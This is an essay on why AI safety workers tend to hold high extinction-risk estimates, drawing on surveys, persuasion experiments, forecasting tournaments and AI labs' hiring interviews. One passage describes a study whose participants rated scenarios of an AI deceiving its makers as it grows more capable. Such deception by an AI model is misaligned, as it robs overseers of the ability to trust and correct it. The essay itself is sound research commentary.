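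One reader doubted that the sample represented the field, suspecting that busy senior researchers would have ignored a survey from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment group had funding for their work, three-quarters had done it for more than a year, and respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others. This addresses the worry that respondents were hobbyists, but doesn't show how they differed from colleagues who didn't answer.

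AE Studio's questions come closer to measuring concern than the EA Survey's personality data do, though support for a policy is not a probability estimate. More than 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The effective altruists surveyed rated how promising various causes were and guessed how others in the movement would rate them. They overestimated the rating for AI risk, guessing an average of 4.43 out of 5 when the actual average was 3.84. Psychologists surveyed by Inbar and Lammers similarly overestimated how liberal their colleagues were.

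### How bad people think extinction would be

Concern about extinction depends on what someone thinks would be lost as well as on how likely the loss is. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. In a talk about testing this comparison, Schubert (2018) explains that Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction, because they would think of the individual deaths. Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was bigger, because extinction would also destroy the whole future.

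In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 British and American adults and British students. As Parfit expected of most people, participants wanted to prevent extinction but didn't find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering. Participants did judge extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

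The usual view in the field therefore isn't completely alien to the public. People can reach it by thinking about a good future, which reading groups encourage. A student might leave such a discussion much more concerned than when she arrived, even though her risk estimate is still 2%. An organiser who noticed only that she had become keener could easily conclude that the arguments about AI had convinced her.

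Values of this kind may weaken the selection of people with high estimates. Suppose people change career when their estimated probability of extinction, multiplied by how bad they think it would be, passes some threshold. If one person thinks extinction is ten times as bad as another does, she might change career at an estimate of 1%, while he would need an estimate of 10%. A field that recruited only people like her could be highly committed and still have a fairly low average estimate. By contrast, someone who joins mainly because he expects to die in the catastrophe must think it quite likely.

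This was a study of moral judgement. The participants didn't estimate the probability of extinction and had no reason to think about AI.

### Who is afraid of AI

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans about AI, half of whom had first spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Their paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, appeared in the *Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science*. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's effects on society, while people who were agreeable, sociable, self-confident or comfortable with technology had more favourable views.

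Despite its title, the paper measured worry and general attitudes. A participant who disagreed that she worried about an AI takeover might have thought it impossible, or she might have given it a 5% chance and preferred not to think about it.

The figures for overall worry are also out of date. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. A month later, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) covered a Chapman University survey that found more fear of AI's effects on politics and the economy than of climate change. The links with personality may have changed too. The belief that AI could destroy humanity may once have been limited to people who were unusually anxious or unusually well read, but it can't be now that most Americans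 hold it.

By October 2025, Travis M. had asked 403 Americans how much each of 16 possible problems with AI worried them, from low-quality content to superintelligence. *Study Report*, an analysis of the answers for the website Clearer Thinking, found that background characteristics, including age, sex, education, politics and religion, together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no difference, but only ten participants called themselves experts, so the survey provides little evidence about the kind of people who apply to MATS.

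The 16 worries were correlated with one another, at 0.48 on average. People who were very worried about scams, for example, were usually more worried than others about superintelligence. This might reflect a general unease about AI, which some people bring to a campus group before hearing any argument about extinction. It could also come from the format, since some people choose high numbers on any list of worries.

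Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, studied attitudes toward the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself, a topic closer to the field's central worry. Among 159 Americans, women reported more fear than men, while politics and education were unrelated to fear. Participants who couldn't program expected somewhat worse consequences than those who could, as did more religious participants compared with less religious ones.

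Together with the make-up of the field, these results count against the idea that fear is what brings people in. Among the public, women are more afraid than men, and people who can't program expect slightly worse consequences than those who can. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among AE Studio's alignment researchers, and technical safety programmes mostly want people who can program. The shortage of women in computing explains only part of the gender imbalance, since MATS puts men at about 80% of software engineers, or four to one. If the most frightened engineers were the ones who went into alignment, and women engineers, like women in general, were more afraid than men, the ratio should have been lower than four to one.

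Other things could keep women away, such as the field already being mostly male, and the sex differences in fear are small. Fear could still matter among people with the same background, so that a nervous physicist might be more likely to apply than one who isn't nervous. But whatever sorts people into technical alignment work is strong enough to outweigh any general pattern in who fears AI.

Findings on personality and attitudes to AI also conflict. Guingrich and Graziano found that sociable people were more positive about AI. A review of earlier work in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026) cites evidence that introverts are more positive, perhaps because a machine spares them from dealing with people. The same review links openness to experience with greater trust in AI. If that link held among applicants to a safety programme, choosing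 the most open ones would lower the average risk estimate. It might not hold, though, because trusting a chatbot is very different from making a forecast about superintelligence.

Only one of these trait studies measured anything like a probability. Its 325 participants read scenarios based on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI deceives its makers as it becomes more intelligent, and judged how plausible and how probable they were. The study also measured the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. Among participants who said they knew about machine learning, these traits were related to how they judged the scenarios. Perhaps people who think a lot about manipulation find it easier to imagine in a machine. However, the result comes from a subgroup, and participants judged the probability that an AI would deceive its makers,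 not that it would kill everyone.

A reader of a forecasting project proposed a more direct link between temperament and risk estimates. In that project, worried and sceptical participants discussed AI for eight weeks and barely moved towards each other, although they largely agreed about what would happen by 2030. The reader suspected that forecasts for 2100 depend on how common people feel terrible and bizarre things are. On this view, neurotic people tend to see the world as dangerous, and open people are readier to entertain strange ideas. Personality changes slowly, so eight weeks of argument wouldn't alter either trait.

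The calm, conscientious men in the EA Survey don't fit the first half of that idea very well. The second half is more plausible, given how much effective altruists enjoy abstract thought. The researchers could test both halves by giving participants a personality questionnaire and checking whether the results predict their estimates for 2100 better than they predict their forecasts for 2030.

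## What entrants believed beforehand, and what courses and debates change

Without knowing what people believed when they started a course, we can't tell whether it persuaded them or attracted people who were already worried. Researchers have recorded people's prior beliefs at a public talk, in a few reading experiments and in a long debate among forecasters, but course organizers have recorded much less.

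### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and others. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the anonymous answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

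The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards, which Kestin and Soares count as 50% and 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because with only seven bands, a few people crossing a boundary can move it by a whole band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times.

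The audience was already very worried when it arrived. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The Harvard audience's mean was 34 points higher than the researchers' before Soares spoke and 41 points higher afterwards, so most of the difference can't be due to the talk. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 question didn't assume unimpeded development and AI had advanced a lot since then. The audience also gave higher numbers than the field's leaders. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, although their question didn't assume unimpeded development either.

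A campus group that advertised a talk with a similar title might get an equally worried audience. But only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia, so they may not resemble people who join reading groups.

How much people's views changed depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

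| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. They may have been catching up on arguments the others already knew, or reacting to a strong case before hearing the best replies to it. Their confidence also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares didn't survey anyone again, so nobody knows whether the newcomers kept their new estimates. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

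The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk weak, the average change among those who stayed is too high.

### Whether doubters know the arguments

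Many people in AI safety think sceptics doubt the risks because they haven't learned the arguments. Field (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a core topic in MIT AI Alignment's reading group. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to say that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (r = −0.23). Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

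Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But scepticism could also lead to unfamiliarity and produce the same correlation, because people who drop out early, as in Trammell's model, may never come across the terminology.

The make-up of the sample could also explain much of the correlation. Safety researchers were about 9% of respondents, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's research. They knew the safety concepts much better than other respondents and were far less likely to think the risks overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. If their familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, including them would produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and doubt, even if the two were unrelated among the other respondents.

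*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in a larger 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those who had thought most about human-level AI were also the most concerned. Here too, they might have become concerned by thinking about it, or thought about it because they were already concerned.

Experiments can distinguish between these interpretations because the experimenter decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The experts also read for only a few minutes, which is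 very little compared with an eight-week course.

In an older and much larger experiment, the blogger Scott Alexander asked about three thousand of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date (Slate Star Codex, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and the AI essays raised it significantly more than the simulation essay did. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

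Alexander's readers also showed a stronger version of Field's correlation, with those who knew little about AI risk considering it less important (r = 0.47). After reading an essay, people with only a little familiarity raised their scores by 0.8 points, not much more than everyone else. The essay should have had a larger effect on them if ignorance were the main reason for their doubts, so the correlation probably owes a lot to who chooses to keep reading. But one essay is a weak treatment, and a conversation might persuade readers whose particular objections the essay could not answer.

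Members of the public changed their beliefs even less. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the main poll gave each participant a single argument without counterarguments. About 20% raised their risk estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. Some of this was noise, since a control argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music was among the three that participants found most compelling. In a first, much smaller round that included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A course's effect on beliefs may therefore depend as much on whether its reading list includes objections as on how good its main arguments are.

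Conversations may change beliefs more than essays do. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed their objections. Gates e-mailed 86 of them five or six months later, and 82 replied. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-up question didn't cover the size or direction of the effect on beliefs. How sympathetic the researchers had been to the arguments during the interview didn't predict whether they would report a lasting effect.

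Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Gates examined many correlations, so this one could be due to chance, and someone can accept an argument as valid without thinking the risk is high. But if the correlation is real, a programme that chose applicants only for research ability might still get people who were more worried than average.

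### Sceptics who studied the question for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagree work together to find out why.

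| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |

Each group's estimate rose or fell by about a fifth, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The debate didn't cause all of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

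These sceptics seem to have engaged with the arguments. They typically spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants did, and at least twice as long as a BlueDot course takes. Both groups could also summarise each other's arguments well. People like these sceptics, who have heard the whole case and still reject it, rarely appear in the field's own statistics.

These sceptics may not be typical. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might change his mind if he read about it. The institute also chose people for their strong disagreement, so it left out anyone the arguments had already moved to the middle. But a selector can't safely assume that an applicant with a very low estimate only needs to do the reading.

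Sceptical participants tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be very surprising. Concerned participants started from the history of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. A reading group that spends its first month on such an argument is likely to lose people who distrust long arguments, including some who would have considered other kinds of evidence.

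Participants also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems could survive and operate without human help. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Conformity could also explain it. In either case, a newcomer to a field where nearly everyone is worried would feel the effect.

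The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the concerned participants gave 40%. One sceptic wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk". Some of the sceptics might count as concerned even though their estimates for this century were tiny.

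Later results give neither group a good reason to defer to the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but AI progress was an exception. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that superforecasters especially underestimated it, and that the surprises included results on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI capabilities have advanced faster than the sceptics assumed, which is some reason to trust the figure of 0.12% less, though not to adopt 20%.

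The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. In the ninth wave, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that returning to the same people may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. A panel like this could detect whether sceptics who were surprised by AI progress raise their risk estimates over the next few years.

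### What courses and hackathons have recorded

No large AI safety course appears to publish its entrants' risk estimates. BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), for example, reports participation instead, with 50% of participants completing a project, up from 36% in the March round, and 67% attending the eighth session.

The organisers of the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals came closer to measuring beliefs. They accepted 168 people, and 83 of them filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Of those, 42% said the course had made them more concerned about AI risk, 5% said it had made them less concerned, and 49% reported no change. People who became more concerned mentioned the number of ways AI could go wrong and the lack of concrete paths to safety. Those who became less concerned said they now appreciated how much researchers disagree.

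The course probably persuaded some people. But the organisers asked only at the end, so participants had to remember how concerned they had been months earlier, and half of them didn't answer. The 42% who said they had become more concerned were about 35 people, or 21% of everyone accepted if nobody else became more concerned. The lead organiser wondered whether there should be a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against, since this one mainly introduced the arguments in favour.

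The same questionnaire asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety. They answered 68% on average, and recalled an average of 57.5% before the course, so they already had most of their interest in the field when they arrived.

The 2022 course has better records, though they are about careers. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on AI safety and 123 were doing so about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot Impact believes most of them wouldn't be in AI safety without the course.

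Screening can't have done much to produce this pattern, because the course made offers to 76% of its 450 applicants. Even if every rejected applicant had lacked interest in AI safety, rejecting them would have raised the share of interested people in the group by at most about a third. Most of the future safety workers had selected themselves by applying. The course may have helped them find jobs sooner, as BlueDot Impact believes, but the course didn't track rejected applicants, so nobody knows how many of them went into AI safety anyway.

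Participants' own accounts vary. In *Thread* (Clifford, 2023), an EA Forum discussion, one person said they became much more motivated during AGI Safety Fundamentals, mainly because the problem came to seem more concrete, but found it hard to separate the course's influence from that of recent events. Another had hoped for more on whether AI really is an existential risk, and said the course "didn't change my mind much" because it included little on that question.

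In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser offered to privately share anonymised results from surveys of people's attitudes before and after two Alignment Jams, which are AI safety hackathons, and from another survey that asked 70 people what had convinced them about AI risk. The hackathon data could show whether a short, practical event changes beliefs. The other survey would be less useful for this, since it leaves out people who heard the same arguments and weren't convinced. People can also have trouble remembering how their views formed. One person gave up on a similar questionnaire partly because they had picked up the subject gradually and couldn't say when they had first heard of it.

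### Following everyone who applies

A large course could answer much of this by asking every applicant for a risk estimate, hidden from selectors as in the test proposed for MATS, and asking again when the course ended. The difference between what applicants first believed and what graduates finally believe would then divide into three parts:

total difference = screening + drop-out + change during the course

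The difference between applicants' average initial risk estimate and finishers' average final estimate has three parts. The effect of screening is the average initial estimate of the people admitted minus that of all applicants. The effect of drop-out is the average initial estimate of those who finish minus that of everyone admitted. The third part is the average change in the finishers' own estimates during the course. Suppose applicants start at an average of 10%, the people admitted start at 12%, and those who finish start at 17% and end at 20%. Screening would account for two points of the ten-point difference, drop-out for five, and change during the course for three.

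Some of the change during the course might have happened anyway, for example because a new model came out and frightened people. To measure the course's own effect, organisers could admit half of the borderline applicants by lottery and compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of six points, roughly the rise at Harvard.

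Everyone would have to answer in the same format, because AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges. The scale would also need to go well below 1%, because on the one used at Harvard, a sceptic at 0.12% and someone at 4% would have given the same answer.

The researchers should contact everyone again after a year or two, including those who were not admitted or did not finish, and ask what they now believe, where they work, and whether they have taken another course. Some of those who lost the lottery will have done so, which would make the first course look less persuasive than it is. Borderline applicants may also be easier or harder to persuade than those a course would clearly admit.

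Even this study would cover only people who had decided to apply. The Harvard audience was far more worried than AI researchers before anyone spoke, so the researchers should also collect estimates from a random sample of students at the same universities, including those who have never heard of the course.

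## What employers test when they hire for mission

Someone who has finished a course and a fellowship still faces a job interview, where employers ask about commitment more directly than course organisers do. They usually call what they want "mission alignment". The phrase could mean that a candidate should think AI is dangerous, or only that she should put the organisation's purpose before her own pay. A candidate with a very low risk estimate can meet the second requirement.

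### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026 that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the different versions.

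Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024) that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". But two former employees told Axios that the interview did not always include the question about money. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025.

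By then, far more people had a financial reason to apply. Anthropic had grown from seven people to about 2,500 by January 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports salaries of up to $850,000 plus equity. One of Axios's sources said Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The money question fits that worry, which is about motives rather than how likely people think a catastrophe is.

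Daniela Amodei wants a formal interview because, she argues, if a company doesn't write down its values and assess candidates against them, interviewers will hire people who seem a bit like themselves. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026, the qualities she said Anthropic looks for included three that don't require a forecast about AI: mission alignment, the ability to work well with others, and integrity, which she described as having made difficult decisions to stand up for one's values, "whatever those are".

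*The Decoder* reports that failing the interview more or less ends an application. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide from the coaching company interviewing.io based on 2026 conversations with Anthropic engineers, calls it the round where most candidates fail. The guide also warns that strong engineers fail the first call with a recruiter because they can't explain why they want to work at Anthropic in particular.

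### What the questions can reveal

Exponent, another coaching company, lists more questions that candidates have reported in its *Anthropic Culture Guide*. According to a question bank on PracHub, an unnamed AI company has asked which risks worry the candidate most. The table sorts five questions by what an honest answer would show.

| Question | Risk estimate | Willingness to give up money | Independence of mind | Ease of rehearsal |
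|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero? | Very little | Some, though the answer commits nobody to anything | Little | Easy |
| What moral quandary have you faced, and how did you handle it? | Almost nothing | Some, if doing the right thing was expensive | A good deal | Harder, because a referee may remember it |
| What concerns do you have about Anthropic's approach? | Some, depending on the criticism | Nothing | Some | Easy |
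| Why Anthropic? | Little | Little | Little | Very easy |
| Which AI risks concern you most? | Which risks come first, not how likely they are | Nothing | Little | Easy |

The stock question assumes that Anthropic has already found a reason to stop. An engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can sincerely say she would accept the loss, because by then she would presumably have learned something that raised her estimate.

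A candidate who thinks the danger from AI is small, and so doubts that Anthropic will ever stop for safety reasons, can more easily say she would accept losing the value of her shares if it did. Suppose she expects to hold $1 million in shares and sees a 1% chance of a stop that makes them worthless. Her expected loss is $10,000. A colleague who cares equally about money but sees a 30% chance has an expected loss of $300,000.

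A candidate with a high estimate of the risk could also give an answer the interviewer dislikes. He might object that less careful companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped.

One person wrote on Blind that they had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and would rather do good while building a business that could sustain itself. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But almost anyone would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including people who would vote for the decision that caused the loss. An interviewer who wants to know whether a candidate would support such a decision would do better to ask that directly than to ask how the candidate would feel.

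Answers to the question about a moral quandary are better evidence of character, because candidates have to describe something that happened. An auditor who resigned over falsified accounts would have an excellent answer without ever having thought about AI. If interviewers follow Daniela Amodei's definition of integrity, someone who lost friends by insisting that AI risk is exaggerated should do as well as someone who left a job over AI risk.

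Candidates who openly doubt the risks may have their best chance when asked about Anthropic's approach. According to the interviewing.io guide, interviewers look for scepticism and prefer thoughtful disagreement to agreement. But the guide also warns that candidates who can't explain why putting safety first matters tend to be rejected, and Exponent treats enthusiasm that ignores the risks as a red flag. A candidate could easily satisfy all this advice by criticising Anthropic for moving too fast, but one who thinks the company exaggerates the danger would better test how much disagreement it wants.

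Anthropic's description of its values sets a low minimum for belief in AI risk. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company asks staff to "hold light and shade", meaning to keep in mind that AI could bring unprecedented risks if things go badly and unprecedented benefits if they go well. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can agree with that, but someone who puts it at zero can't. Someone who puts it at 95% and thinks nobody should build such systems would have trouble accepting the part about benefits, and few such people would apply to a company that builds them. Anthropic may therefore lose people at both extremes.

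Anthropic's mission is broad. In an interview at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei described AI safety as a "radical" form of responsibility for the technology. Her examples ranged from biological weapons and cyberwarfare to misinformation and child safety. A candidate who worries mainly about what chatbots do to teenagers could therefore sincerely support the mission while thinking extinction very unlikely.

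### A doubter who could pass but might not apply

A security engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could still have a good answer to every question in the table. Suppose she is very worried about cyberattacks, and once held up a product launch because of a flaw and lost her bonus. She would give up her shares if Anthropic found that its models were too dangerous to sell, and she thinks its leaders talk too much about the end of the world.

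Someone who doesn't fear extinction from AI may never apply to Anthropic. Axios counted six uses of the word "mission" on the company's careers page, and a reader might conclude that Anthropic wants people who do have that fear. Preparing would also take time. In its guide, interviewing.io tells candidates to read two long essays by Dario Amodei and Anthropic's statement of its views on safety, and to watch at least one long interview with him. People who already find these ideas compelling would have less to prepare, because they have probably read and watched most of this material for pleasure.

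High pay attracts people who would not have come for the mission. As pay rises, applicants' beliefs about AI should become more like those of other good engineers, and employers have to rely more on the interview to find committed people.

Impressions of the resulting workforce vary. In an online exchange, one person said Anthropic employed a huge number of merely good engineers who wouldn't gladly stop work if its leaders thought it was getting too close to AGI. Another, who had talked to engineers there, replied that the vast majority were conscious of extinction risk and would probably be happy to stop. Talking to a few engineers gives weaker evidence than a survey would, and the company has grown so quickly that it may have changed since.

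### Coached answers

Some candidates pay for coaching. *The Decoder* puts the average cost at $4,600 and reports that current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic coach anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. At those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by a little over two percentage points.

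Much of this coaching covers programming, where practice can make someone better at the job, but practising a question about giving up money mainly makes someone better at answering it. Suppose 40 of every 100 candidates are committed, meaning they would really give up the money, and the interviewer passes 90% of them and 30% of the others. Committed people then make up 67% of those who pass. If half of the uncommitted candidates get coaching that raises their pass rate to 80%, that share falls to 52%, so the interview improves on the original 40% by 12 percentage points instead of 27.

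The interviewing.io guide advises against memorising answers and claims that interviewers are good at spotting people who do. It says that rehearsed answers tend to be complete and emotionally flat, while candidates who answer genuinely are messier and might start in the wrong place or correct themselves. This is probably true, but anyone who reads the guide can rehearse these imperfections too. The guide also tells candidates to be sceptical and not a "fanboy", which gives people who agree with Anthropic about everything a reason to invent a disagreement.

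Honest candidates who don't know the expected style may be at the greatest disadvantage. The person who wrote on Blind, for example, answered frankly about money, and a coach would have told them to rephrase the answer.

References are harder to coach than interview answers. According to the same guide, Anthropic asks referees how a candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work, and a former manager can say whether the candidate really did delay that product launch. Anthropic could also check its interviewers' judgement against employees' later donations. It matches donations of equity one for one, up to 25% of an employee's grant, so it could see whether those who gave the best interview answers about the stock give more of it away. This would test what people said against what they did, but generosity isn't the same as commitment to AI safety, and the comparison would leave out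 everyone who failed the interview.

### How other employers describe what they want

OpenAI also hires for mission, but its mission puts more weight on building the technology. According to its *Interview guide*, the company looks for people who are passionate about building safe AGI for everyone, open to feedback, and aligned with its mission and values. The guide recommends that candidates read the company's charter, and OpenAI's head of recruiting advises them to be ready to explain why they want to work there (OpenAI, 2025). None of the company's five published core values, as Exponent lists them, is about danger. They start with "AGI focus" and include being "intense and scrappy" and making something people love.

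Someone who thinks AGI will arrive soon and almost certainly go well could match that list perfectly, while someone who puts the risk at 60% might find it hard to be passionate about building AGI. So an employer can select strongly for mission alignment and end up with staff who are less worried than its applicants.

METR, a nonprofit, develops ways to measure what AI systems can do on their own and to track the risk of losing control of them. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. It lists no stage for testing beliefs about risk. METR's *Operations Lead*, a job advertisement, did suggest that a good candidate would care about assessing catastrophic risk from AI. Someone who doubts that the risk is high can care just as much about assessing it, since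 an assessment might show that it is low. In a 2026 advertisement, METR also promised to be honest about results that contradict prevailing views.

A two-day work trial makes it hard for a candidate to fake skill or interest in the subject. She also has lunch both days with people who may be very worried about AI, and if she isn't, she might seem like a worse fit for reasons that have little to do with her work.

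The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has much less freedom to consider applicants' beliefs. It follows civil service rules, which require it to recruit "by merit on the basis of fair and open competition" (AI Security Institute, *Software Engineer*) and to publish its selection criteria. For one technical research role, the institute listed twelve areas of required skill and experience, including writing code efficiently, knowledge of how frontier models are trained, and interpersonal skills. The closest to a belief was knowledge of AI safety research, which a sceptic could also have.

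This makes the institute a useful comparison. If its researchers are as worried as Anthropic's, culture interviews probably don't explain the worry at Anthropic. The comparison would need to account for differences in pay and in the people each employer attracts, but a short anonymous survey at both would be enough to start.

### The argument over value alignment in effective altruism

Effective altruists have argued for years about how much an organisation should care whether its staff share its values. The main argument for caring is that as organisations grow, employees start to do things that are good for themselves but bad for the organisation, such as fudging figures to look successful, asking for staff they don't need, or making decisions whose problems will appear after they have moved on. Managers can't watch everyone, so it helps if staff want the organisation to achieve its purpose.

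Hiring for mission helps more when managers can't easily measure success. A trading firm can see how much money someone makes and pay them accordingly, but a research group that wants to improve the long-term future may not know for decades whether a project was useful. One manager who drew this contrast put competence first in most hiring, and cared a great deal about alignment with the mission only when giving someone power over decisions or many staff. The manager thought that hiring only effective altruists would have stopped the organisation from growing.

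The manager also said that Sam Bankman-Fried had significantly influenced these ideas. Bankman-Fried was among the best-known effective altruists, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Shared values evidently don't guarantee honest conduct, and people who trust a colleague for sharing their values may check that colleague's figures less carefully.

Critics argue that hiring for mission leaves too few candidates and leads organisations to undervalue experience. One pointed out that Coca-Cola recruits people who have done similar jobs elsewhere by offering them money, and doesn't look for a deep love of sugary drinks. This argument is persuasive for an accountant or an office manager, but less so for a researcher who chooses her own questions, because what she cares about affects what she works on.

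Someone at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, wanted it to hire more experts from outside effective altruism. They made a spreadsheet of every major problem the charity had run into and noted whether having outside experts had helped. To their dismay, outsiders had done better in about as many cases as effective altruists had. A colleague who did a similar exercise also got mixed results.

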